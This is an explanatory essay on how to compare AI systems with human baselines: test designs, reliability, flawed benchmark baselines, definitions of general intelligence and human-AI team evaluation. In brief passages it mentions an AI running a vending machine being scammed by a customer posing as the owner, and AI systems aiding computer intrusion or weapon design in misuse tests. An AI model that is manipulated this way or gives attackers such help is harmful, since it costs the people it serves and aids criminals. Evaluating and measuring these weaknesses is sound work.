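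The best AI models ranked above every human group on scientific knowledge, with a probability of 85–95%. On agentic capabilities, they were about level with skilled generalists. On fluid intelligence, they were probably above average people but below experts. However, four of the ten runs of the calculation placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models ranked below the average person on fluid intelligence. These results predate GPT-6 Astra, whose ARC-AGI-2 score would presumably improve the AI result on that ability. People ranked higher on legacy QA, but only because nobody had given those older tests to the leading models.

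## Testing people on the same broad set of tasks

In the four-hundred-task test, the accountant attempted every question, so testers can compare her score of 67.5% directly with the AI system's 70%. Real studies rarely use a crossed design, in which the same people attempt all the tasks. Most benchmark teams instead give each person a few tasks, or only tasks from their own field.

### What a crossed design would cost

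The main obstacle is time. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced OpenAI's test of paid work, reports that a task takes a professional seven hours on average. At that rate, one person would need 9,240 hours, or about 4.6 years of full-time work, to complete all 1,320 tasks. A table in the appendix gives a higher average of 8.63 hours, which would raise the total to about 11,400 hours, or 5.7 years.

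Neither figure is precise. The professionals estimated the times themselves, though reviewers from the same occupations checked them. A few very long projects, the longest taking 605 hours, pull the average above the median of four hours. For the 220 public tasks, OpenAI's median is five hours, but a separate set of estimates in *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) has a median of 2.34 hours.

At median American wages, paying one person to attempt the full set would cost about $517,000. Paying twenty people would cost more than $10 million, and they would produce 26,400 pieces of work. OpenAI's examiners took 109 minutes on average to assess an AI model's work on a public task. At that speed, marking all the work would take 48,000 hours.

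Even these figures are too low for a single contestant. The times are for professionals in their own occupations, and she would spend most of those years on work she had never trained for. She would also learn a lot during the test, so she would be more capable by the end of it than at the start.

### Why one person's total depends on the tasks

A smaller test is cheaper but may give a different result. For example, suppose many other people take the four-subject test along with the accountant, and their scores are as follows.

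| | Geometry | Tax | Contracts | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all participants | 50 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 55 |
| Accountant, if she were equally far ahead in every subject | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 82.5 | 67.5 |
| Accountant's actual score | 35 | 90 | 60 | 85 | 67.5 |
| Difference | −27.5 | +27.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 | 0 |

Three kinds of variation affect her scores. She scores 12.5 points above the average participant overall, which is variation between people. Software is easier than the other subjects, which is variation between tasks. The last row shows the person-by-task interaction, which is how much better or worse she does on each task than expected from her overall level and the task's difficulty.

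Differences in difficulty cancel out when both contestants take the same tasks. The interaction doesn't, so it determines how far anyone can trust one person's total. If σ²_p is the variance between people, σ²_pt is the variance from the interaction (including random error) and n is the number of tasks, the reliability of a total is

Reliability = σ²_p / (σ²_p + σ²_pt/n)

A reliability of 1 means that any other sample of similar tasks would rank people in the same order. Testers often aim for 0.80.

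*Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) uses crossed studies of schoolchildren and American military personnel to estimate these variances for practical tasks, such as finding out what is inside a sealed box by connecting wires to it.

| People and tasks | Share of variance from person-by-task interaction | Tasks needed for a reliability of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
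| Pupils, science experiments | 82% | 23 |
| Pupils, mathematics | 49% | 15 |
| Pupils, California's science assessment | 48% | 8 |
| Navy machinists | 60% | 17 |
| Marine Corps riflemen | 55% | 35 |

All these tasks came from a single school subject or job. Specialists show the same pattern. Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians*, had 18 anaesthetists each manage two simulated emergencies. The correlation between their two performances was only about 0.2, and the researchers estimated that reaching a reliability of 0.70 would take more than 20 scenarios. Eighteen people are too few for a precise estimate, but *Multiple tutorial-based assessments* found a similar pattern with nearly 400 students in each of two year groups. Differences between students explained only 8–10% of the variance, while the interaction between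 students and course units explained 28–36%.

Some of a person's apparent talent for a task may come from having a good day. Shavelson and colleagues had 26 pupils do the same two experiments in May and again in October. The largest share of the variance, 59%, came from pupils doing better on one experiment in May and on the other in October. A study that tests everyone once can't separate these shifts from lasting strengths, although using more tasks reduces the effect of both.

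None of this matters if the claim is only about the particular questions in the test. Usually, though, the four hundred questions stand for a much larger set, so it helps to spread them over many kinds of work. A thousand geometry problems would measure the accountant's geometry very precisely but not her tax advice. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory to AI agents and estimates that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of model rankings across varied work from 0.44 to 0.75.

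### Cheaper designs and how they fail

Testers can save time by using only short tasks, but the results may not show who is better at long ones. A quarter of GDPval's tasks take a professional two hours or less. The AI models of 2025 did best against professionals on these tasks, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. Using only those tasks would have overstated how well the models did against professionals across the full set.

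Giving each person a random subset of the questions also saves effort. If 100 people each answer 40 of the 400 questions, each question gets ten answers on average. That is enough to estimate the average person's score, assuming people don't drop out because they find their questions hard. But it makes the top scorer look better than she is. Suppose 50 people all have the same 60% chance of getting any question right. If each answers 20 questions, the highest score will be about 83% on average. With 100 questions each, it will still be about 71%.

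Planned missing data is a more careful version of this. The testers could divide the 400 questions into ten blocks of 40 and give each person three blocks, which would take 30 hours at 15 minutes per question. A statistical model would then estimate how each person would have done on the other seven.

The estimates can be badly wrong for someone whose ability varies widely between subjects. Suppose the accountant's blocks contain no geometry. She averages 78.3% on the other three subjects, 21.7 points above the other participants. A simple model that assumes she has the same lead in every subject would predict 71.7% for her geometry, but she would have scored 35%. Her estimated average would be 76.7%, above the AI system's 70%, even though she would have scored below the AI system if she had taken every question.

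A better model could learn that skill at tax doesn't imply skill at geometry, but only from people who attempted both. If nobody did, the model has to rely on assumptions, which Hardy and colleagues warn can produce an estimate but can't replace the missing evidence. The blocks therefore have to overlap. With 150 people, the testers could give each pair of blocks to ten of them. That would help the model estimate how closely the subjects are related, although a prediction for any one person would remain uncertain.

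Borrowing human scores from earlier studies costs almost nothing, but the comparison is fair only if the old and new tasks are equally hard. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark of interactive psychology experiments, takes nearly all its human baselines from published work. In its picture-recognition task, the new pictures are probably easier than the original photographs, so people would likely score above the published baseline on this version, and the AI agents probably look better than they should. *CogArena* describes a plan to replace the borrowed scores by testing people on all ten tasks.

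### How language tests got their human scores

Some claims of superhuman performance have relied on weak human baselines. By 2023, the best AI systems outscored the human baseline on six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, an English-language benchmark, and on both versions of SQuAD, a set of reading questions about Wikipedia articles. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined where the human scores came from.

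| SuperGLUE task | Questions people answered | How the human score was calculated |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 100, or 3% of the test | Majority vote of five workers |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 500, or about 17% | Majority vote of five workers |
| WiC (whether a word has the same meaning twice) | 300, or 21% | Average of individual scores |
| MultiRC (reading several sentences) | All 166 | Majority vote of four people |

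On BoolQ, the human baseline was 89.0% on a sample of 100 questions, while the best of the leading AI systems scored 92.4% on the full set. The human score has a margin of error of about six points, so the small sample alone could explain the difference.

Majority votes, by contrast, raised the human scores. If five workers each have an independent 80% chance of being right, their majority is right 94% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller, because people tend to make the same mistakes.

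SQuAD's first version probably made people look worse at the task than they were. It took one worker's answer as the human answer and used other workers' answers as the key. Someone who highlighted "in 1066" could then lose points because another worker had highlighted "1066", although both had understood the text.

Some answer keys were wrong. One passage explains that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key gives "true" as the answer to whether washing your hair with it is bad. A careful reader who answers "false" loses a mark, but an AI system trained on thousands of similar examples can pick up patterns that lead to the expected answer without good evidence for it.

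Workers earned from $3.60 an hour on one SuperGLUE task to $23.75 on six others, and their pay for MultiRC is unknown. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay contributed to low scores, but they couldn't test this because the better-paid workers did different tasks. They concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance or that people were still better.

### What has improved, and what a report should state

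Researchers now match the conditions for people and AI systems more closely. In AppSci-Bench, Srivastava and colleagues marked both sides' work in the same way and excluded anyone who had written the tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn also gave both sides equal budgets in TasteVal, but each expert worked only in a familiar field, so the results can't be used to compare an AI system with one person across all the fields. Burnell and colleagues proposed a protocol that would allow this comparison if everyone in the sample attempted all the tasks.

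Reporting has improved less. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, from August 2025, has two levels of requirement for a human baseline.

| | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications | How testers recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Results | Summary of human scores | Margins of error, reasons for the choice of statistics, and differences from the AI system's test |
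| Conditions | Time allowed and available resources | How testers motivated people, how long they actually took, and any problems |

Under STREAM, developers who have no human baseline must explain why and offer another way to interpret the AI system's score. They should also state which results would have changed their conclusions and whether they registered this in advance. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading AI models from spring 2025 with these criteria and found noticeable gaps, especially in example questions and in how testers had drawn out the models' abilities.

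The standard covers reporting, not the quality of the test. A team that tested five unmotivated students on 3% of the questions could still get full credit for describing them. For a broad comparison, the most useful addition would be a table of every person's score on every task. Declerck and colleagues recommend publishing individual answers so that others can recalculate the human score. From a complete table, a reader could calculate scores for the average person, the best single person, the specialist composite and the pooled panel.

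### Pay, fatigue and hidden AI use

Paying people a bonus for each solved task gives them a reason to abandon hard ones, as may have happened in the ARC-AGI-3 study. If the claim is about the total score, a bonus based on that score fits better, although it can make cheating more attractive.

Someone who works for 100 hours will get tired, and it is partly fair for that to affect their score in a contest between one person and one AI system. A composite of specialists' scores doesn't reflect this fatigue because each specialist does only a small part of the work. But if everyone does geometry last, their geometry scores will be too low. Giving each person the tasks in a different random order prevents this, and lets the testers measure fatigue by comparing people who did a task early with people who did it late.

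Participants who secretly use AI shrink the measured gap between people and the AI system. If people average h without help, the AI system averages a, and a share c of participants submit the AI system's answers as their own, the gap shrinks from a − h to (1 − c)(a − h). For example, if people average 60% without help, the AI system averages 90%, and 30% of participants cheat, the human baseline rises to 69% and the gap falls from 30 points to 21. On tasks where people do better than the AI system, cheating lowers the baseline instead.

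If people are told to work without AI, testers need a way to check that they do. STREAM's example of a well-reported baseline is an invented study in which experts work remotely with full internet access, except for AI tools. The example doesn't explain how testers would know if someone used a chatbot. A supervised room with locked-down computers is safer, though more expensive. Where AI assistance is normal in the job, testers can openly collect work done with and without it. The 83 extra office tasks in *Joules-to-GDP* come with one version by an expert alone and another by an expert with AI.

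### A study that someone could run

A crossed study, in which every person does every task, is feasible with shorter tasks but not with the full GDPval. The testers could publish the plan for it before anyone starts.

1. Sample. Recruit 100 adults, representative of those who finished secondary school. If some drop out, replace them with similar people and report how many left.
2. Tasks. Draw five tasks at random from each of 16 kinds of work, for a total of 80. Keep them private, and have independent experts check the answer key before the test.
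3. Time and money. Allow 40 hours, divided into ten sessions of four hours with eight tasks each. Participants decide how to divide each session, and the AI system gets the same elapsed time. Pay people $40 an hour plus a bonus for their total score, and limit the AI system's costs to $160 per session. Each side submits one answer per task.
4. Tools. Provide the same browser, spreadsheet and reference works to both sides, with AI services blocked. Hold a practice session on different tasks first.
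5. Scoring. Mark each answer from 0 to 100 against a published rubric, without knowing who produced it. Average the scores with equal weight for each kind of work. Run the AI system through the whole test five times and use its average.

Basic pay would be $160,000 for 4,000 hours. Marking the people's 8,000 answers would take another 1,333 hours at ten minutes each. With 80 tasks, the reliability of a person's total would be above 0.9 if the tasks were as closely related as those that Shavelson and colleagues studied. Broader tasks are probably less closely related, but even if the reliability of a single task were only 0.05, the reliability of the total would be 0.81.

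Answers can contain clues to who wrote them. In GDPval, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. To hide the author's identity, the testers could put all answers into a common format and remove such clues where this doesn't change the content. They should also have two examiners mark a sample of the answers, since GDPval's experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

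The plan also has to define when the AI system has beaten a typical adult. Its average should be higher than those of at least 60 of the 100 participants. A system exactly as good as the median adult would meet this threshold only about 3% of the time, because of who happened to be sampled. The system should also stay ahead of the median participant when the testers leave out any one of the 16 kinds of work.

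Showing that the AI system can beat the best of the 100 people requires a second round, because the top scorer was probably lucky as well as good. She and the AI system would take 80 new tasks under the same conditions. If the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 40 points across tasks, the AI system needs an average lead of about nine points to win, and a smaller lead for either side counts as a draw.

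## Whether aggregate breadth is the right measure of beating a human

Suppose an AI system scores higher than 70 of the 100 adults on the 40-hour test. By the plan's rule, it has beaten a typical adult. Critics could accept every score and still object that an average over 16 kinds of work is the wrong measure. Some would instead compare the system with specialists, or look at its weakest skill or how fast it learns. Others would rather not hold contests between AI systems and people at all.

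### Judging an AI system like one person

Chen, Belkin and two colleagues made a prominent case for breadth in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026. Their answer is yes. They require both breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within each), but not mastery of every field, because no individual has it.

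Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence in their argument.

| Tier | Evidence | Leading models in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Meet it |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Meet it |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not required, since few people achieve them |

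For the first tier, Johnson mentions a March 2025 study in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

Chen and colleagues want the same standard of evidence for people and machines. Nobody looks inside another person's head to check for understanding, and we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than current models provide. This is a good argument against using a specialist composite as the standard for general intelligence.

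Weak evidence is enough for people because their abilities usually occur together. Someone who can hold a good conversation can almost certainly remember it the next day. GPT-5 was excellent at mathematics but couldn't store new memories, a combination that is extremely rare in people. The same answers therefore justify a broader conclusion about a person than about an AI system, but testers can test the system's other abilities directly.

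They also have to decide which abilities to include. The Comment first defines general intelligence informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. It later sets aside movement, noting that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. In the discussion of Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story objects that the Comment calls requiring a body an anthropocentric bias, although its own definition is anthropocentric. In a contest, leaving out movement removes tasks that favour people.

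### Same answers, different processes

*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a reply in *Nature*, objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two comparable black boxes. Scientists don't fully understand how the human mind produces behaviour, but engineers built language models and know that they statistically predict the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain what the models do without assuming intelligence. To establish general intelligence in a machine, researchers would have to find behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

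If explaining how a system works meant it wasn't intelligent, people would stop counting as intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain. Nor can anyone work out whether a model can prepare a tax return just from knowing that it predicts text. Leon Bergen, a co-author of the Comment, thinks researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better version of the objection at Daily Nous. In principle, a large enough look-up table could reply suitably to anything a person typed, without any intelligence. How an answer was produced is therefore relevant evidence. A shopper can normally recognise fruit at a glance, but she should look more closely if she knows people have been making convincing imitations.

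A look-up table containing all the answers would still beat the accountant on the four hundred tasks, and the examiner would be right to give it the marks. But we could infer nothing from its score about how it would do on questions outside the table. Maudlin's objection therefore matters when someone generalises from the test to other tasks, though keeping the test tasks private reduces the problem.

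In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the Comment's argument to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. Claiming that an AI system scored higher than a person doesn't require this theory, although claiming that it is intelligent may.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, give an example in which the process behind an answer affects who should win. People and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions and often reached the same final ratings. But when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings.

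Suppose a person answers 70 of 100 questions, gets 63 right and leaves 30 blank. An AI system answers all 100 and gets 70 right. If only correct answers count, the AI system wins 70 to 63. If each wrong answer subtracts a mark, the person wins 56 to 40. The second rule is better for jobs where a confident mistake is worse than no answer, such as deciding which medicine a patient can safely take.

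Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that success on many benchmarks doesn't establish general intelligence, because models can fail when conditions change slightly. This is a good reason to vary the tasks. Their claim that models struggle with long tasks now looks weaker, since GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish some that take a person a working week.

In Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a reader objects that Chen and colleagues compare AI with a single human while allowing the AI memory, data and energy that no human has. The reader suggests requiring both to use equal energy and space, and likens the current comparison to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and claiming to have achieved flight, as birds do.

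A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so 100 hours of thinking takes 2 kilowatt-hours. A server with eight AI chips that draws 10 kilowatts would use that much in 12 minutes, although it can serve many users at once. An energy limit makes sense for studying how efficient intelligence can be, but a client who wants a tax return will probably care more about the bill, which already includes the cost of electricity.

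### Work that people divide among specialists

Breadth may also matter less at work than it does in a test. In the earlier example, the AI system beat a geometer, a tax adviser and a lawyer overall but lost to each in their own field. A firm that employs all three needs each of them only for work in that field. If it cares only about quality, it has no reason to replace any of them with the AI system, though it might replace a generalist.

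Todd interprets OpenAI's definition of AGI as requiring that employers prefer the AI system to a person for almost any job. This is much harder than beating most people's average score across many tasks.

Exams can also miss part of what specialists know. In the discussion on his blog, Leiter Reports, the legal scholar Brian Leiter says that law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because models learn from written decisions, which leave out some of the real reasons for a ruling. A model could therefore do very well in a law exam and still predict court decisions poorly.

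Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, extend the case for specialists to machines. They argue that when computing power is limited, a system that concentrates on one problem should outperform one that covers many. Their example is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins. They doubt that an AI system that had to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry would match a specialist at either task.

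The argument is weaker than it looks because one product can contain many specialised systems. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves note that some large models send each query to specialised parts of the model. General-purpose systems have also done very well in some specialist fields, such as research mathematics.

A general system also has an advantage over a group of specialists, because a client doesn't have to coordinate several people. Suppose a project needs geometry, then tax advice, then a contract. Each specialist works at a standard of 90, but each handover preserves only a share r of the value, so the three specialists deliver 90r². An AI system that does everything at a standard of 70 and loses nothing between stages delivers 70, so it wins if each handover loses more than about 12%. With ten specialists and nine handovers, a loss of 3% each time would be enough.

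The AI system may also have such losses. It can forget what it did at an earlier stage, and several copies working together have to coordinate much as people do.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) give another reason to prefer breadth in *On the Measure of a Model*. They argue that narrow AI systems are often brittle and hard to maintain across different settings, so a system needs generality to stay reliable when its tasks change. For example, a firm with a separate program for each form has a problem whenever the government introduces a new one.

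One broad system probably has the greatest advantage on small jobs that involve several fields, especially if the client doesn't know which specialist to call. Breadth matters much less when one part of the job has to be done extremely well. Most people on trial for murder, for example, would choose an excellent lawyer over a system that is mediocre at law but can also help in other fields.

### When one bad step ruins the job

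Many jobs fail if any necessary step fails. Economists call this O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. If a job has n necessary steps, and step i succeeds with probability pᵢ independently of the others, the whole job succeeds with probability

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

| Ten necessary steps | Average success per step | Success of the whole job |
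|---|---|---|
| All at 95% | 95% | 60% |
| Nine at 99%, one at 20% | 91.1% | 18% |

The averages differ by less than four points, but the first system completes more than three times as many jobs. P is the geometric mean of the ten success rates, raised to the tenth power.

Making all nine strong steps perfect would hardly help the second system, which would still complete only 20% of the jobs. Raising the weak step from 20% to 60% would triple its completion rate to 55%. If a person took over that step and succeeded 95% of the time, the rate would be 87%.

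Todd's list of AI weaknesses in early 2026 includes running a vending machine while someone tries to scam the AI. A system could order stock, set prices and keep accounts almost perfectly, and still lose the business's money because it believes a customer who claims to be the owner.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent. With ten steps at 95%, the whole job would succeed 95% of the time if the steps always failed together, and 50% of the time if no two ever failed in the same job. For the system with one weak step, the range is much narrower, from 11% to 20%.

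It also assumes that nobody can correct a mistake. Goldfeder and colleagues cite a similar formula from Yann LeCun, one of their co-authors, for models that write one piece of text at a time. The formula is P = (1 − e)ⁿ, where P is the chance of success, e is the chance of an error at each step, and n is the number of steps. With a 1% error rate, a 1,000-step job would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. AI systems now complete tasks that probably involve many more steps, so they must make far fewer serious errors or correct many of them.

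Even limited checking makes the whole job much more likely to succeed. Suppose a system succeeds at each of the ten steps 95% of the time, detects 80% of its failures and retries those steps once. Each step then succeeds 98.8% of the time, and the whole job succeeds 89% of the time instead of 60%.

People are bad at some steps of a job too. An accountant who can't write a contract asks a lawyer, so a test that forbids her from asking anyone underestimates how often she would finish the job in practice. Such a test also underestimates an AI system that is allowed to ask for help in practice.

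The best solution is to test whole jobs. If an AI system finishes 18 of 100 jobs, its average is 18%, which already includes the full effect of the weak step. An average is misleading when testers mark the ten steps separately and treat the result as the share of jobs completed.

### Learning new skills or using existing ones

Even a test of whole jobs measures only what a contestant can do now. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, instead defined intelligence in 2019 as "skill-acquisition efficiency". This is how much skill a system gains, taking into account what it started with, how much experience it needed and how different the new tasks are from the old ones.

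Suppose two bookkeepers score 80 on a test of the same accounting software, one after 10 hours of practice and the other after 100. The test measures only their present skill, which is equal, but a firm that plans to change its software every year should hire the first because they learned faster.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks that they can't. They would measure it by how fast the system learns new skills. They point out that the number of possible skills is practically unlimited, so no one could test them all.

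They also reject human performance as the standard. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, yet ordinary computers beat him easily. They conclude that he is good at chess only compared with other people, and that human intelligence feels general because people don't notice what they can't do.

Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, reply that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have unlimited time or memory, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Those limits matter more for a contest, which always has a limit of its own. But they don't make human performance useless as a standard, since people now do most of the work that AI systems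 would take over.

Chen and colleagues defend judging by present performance, arguing that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a certain level is just as good as one who needed one. At Daily Nous, Elisa Freschi replies that the difference in data between a child and a language model is too large for this comparison. She thinks the difference suggests that the child recognises a pattern while the model relies on the sheer amount of text. The two sides are answering different questions. The two chess masters would draw a match today, but the fast learner would probably have an advantage if the rules changed tomorrow.

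Learning speed is no easier to measure than present skill. Suppose an AI system reaches a score of 50 in 1 hour and 80 in 100 hours, while a person takes 5 hours and 40 hours to reach the same scores. The AI system is faster to 50 but slower to 80. The result also depends on which skills the testers choose. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the definition to useful tasks but leave open how to define usefulness, so testers must still decide how to choose and weight tasks.

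Dhar and colleagues defend performance across tasks as the more basic measure. Like Majumdar, they define generality as expected performance over a chosen task distribution. People can use this definition without believing in a hidden trait called intelligence or agreeing on a permanent list of important tasks. Dhar and colleagues also found that users didn't always prefer the AI models that scored best on the ARC puzzles. But user preference isn't the same as broad ability, so this is only weak evidence against tests of intelligence.

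Dhar and colleagues don't think an average is enough. Suppose tasks range in difficulty from 0 to 10, with equal numbers at every level. System A solves everything up to 5 and nothing harder, while system B solves half the tasks at every level. Both average 50%, but only A is dependable on easy tasks. They therefore add a second measure, which is higher when a system's successes are less spread out across difficulty levels. By their formula, A scores 0.31 and B scores 0.15.

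This second measure is useful only for comparing systems with similar averages. A system that solved nothing above difficulty 1 would score about 3.5, and one that solved every task would score 0.11. Used alone, the measure would rank the nearly useless system as the most general of the four.

The two sides are closer than they seem, because a test of performance can include learning. The four-hundred-task test requires learning unfamiliar software, and ARC-AGI-3 requires learning its games. Neither can show what someone would learn in a year, so a short test will always miss part of what Chollet's definition covers.

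### Testing people and AI systems together

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) propose shifting the emphasis from contests to human-AI teams, to learn how much more a person can achieve with an AI system. They give three main reasons.

First, benchmarks influence what developers build. If success means beating people, developers have a reason to build replacements for workers instead of tools that make workers more productive. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this will increase inequality and leave people with less power.

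Second, contests leave out skills that a good colleague needs, such as asking questions, admitting uncertainty and helping others learn. Bansal and colleagues found that maximising an AI system's own accuracy can make the human-AI team perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when a more complex system will be wrong.

Third, testing an AI system alone can miss both benefits and dangers. Woelfle and colleagues found that people working with AI assessed systematic reviews with 89–96% accuracy, better than people or AI alone. In Z. Chen and J. Chan's experiment on creative work, non-experts who used a language model for feedback came closer to experts' quality. Experts did worse when the model wrote the first draft, apparently because they stayed too close to it.

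Adding an AI system doesn't always help. Kulveit and colleagues also cite research by Schmutz and colleagues in which AI teammates often reduced communication, coordination and trust. Kulveit and colleagues accept that tests with people are slow and expensive, and that results vary with each person's skill at using AI. They propose screening AI systems alone first, using simulated people for quick experiments, and saving real participants for systems close to release.

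A proposed first study would test software developers and an AI system on real problems from open-source projects under four conditions: a developer alone, the AI system alone, both working together at the same time, and both working in turns. Testers would record the quality and speed of the work and how often people were right to accept or overrule the AI system. They would also test whether people had become better or worse at working without it.

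Two of the study's four conditions test the person and the AI system alone. The study needs them, even though comparing the two is the contest that the proposal is meant to move beyond. If T is the team's score and H and A are the scores of the person and the AI system alone, the gain from working together is T − max(H, A). Without H and A, a tester can't tell whether the team did well because they cooperated or because one of them was very good. In AppSci-Bench, people working with Claude Opus 4.8 beat the model alone by 4 points, so the gain was at most that. It was less if the people would have beaten the model on their own, but their own scores are unknown.

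Team tests don't automatically discourage replacing people, either, because a system could get an excellent team score by doing all the work while the person watches. Testers would catch this with the proposed measures of learning and control, but only if they gave those measures enough weight.

Kulveit and colleagues would keep separate tests, which they consider useful for basic screening and necessary for systems such as driverless cars. A head-to-head result also helps an employer decide whether a person should stay involved, as in the earlier example of the programmer.

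### Which comparison for which purpose

| Purpose | Comparator | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific claim about general ability | Individual people who all attempt the same tasks | Average score and ability profile, including new tasks |
| Hiring | A typical specialist in that job, with and without AI | Whole jobs completed, and the cost including checks and corrections |
| Forecasting | The staff whose work the system might take over | How much output changes with and without the system |
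| Risk assessment | Similar people without the AI system, and existing defences | The most harmful things the system can do, alone or with a person |

A researcher making a scientific claim needs to report the ability profile as well as the average, because a high average can hide a serious weakness.

An employer should start with the job rather than the person. If the job is to prepare tax returns, breadth matters only as far as that work requires it.

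Forecasters may need an even narrower comparison. Todd expects the ability to automate AI research to have large effects because it could speed up AI progress, possibly before AI can do most other jobs. Forecasters who rely on a broad average could therefore notice this ability late. To test whether AI has taken over such research, he suggests asking whether progress would slow more if a company stopped using its AI than if it dismissed all its human researchers.

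An average can be badly misleading for risk assessment, because a system that is very bad at tax, contracts and geometry could still be dangerous if it is very good at breaking into computers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that tests for misuse, such as helping someone design a biological weapon, test a person and an AI system together. If the ten-step job above were an attack, the system would succeed 18% of the time alone, but 87% of the time with a criminal who could do the system's weak step.
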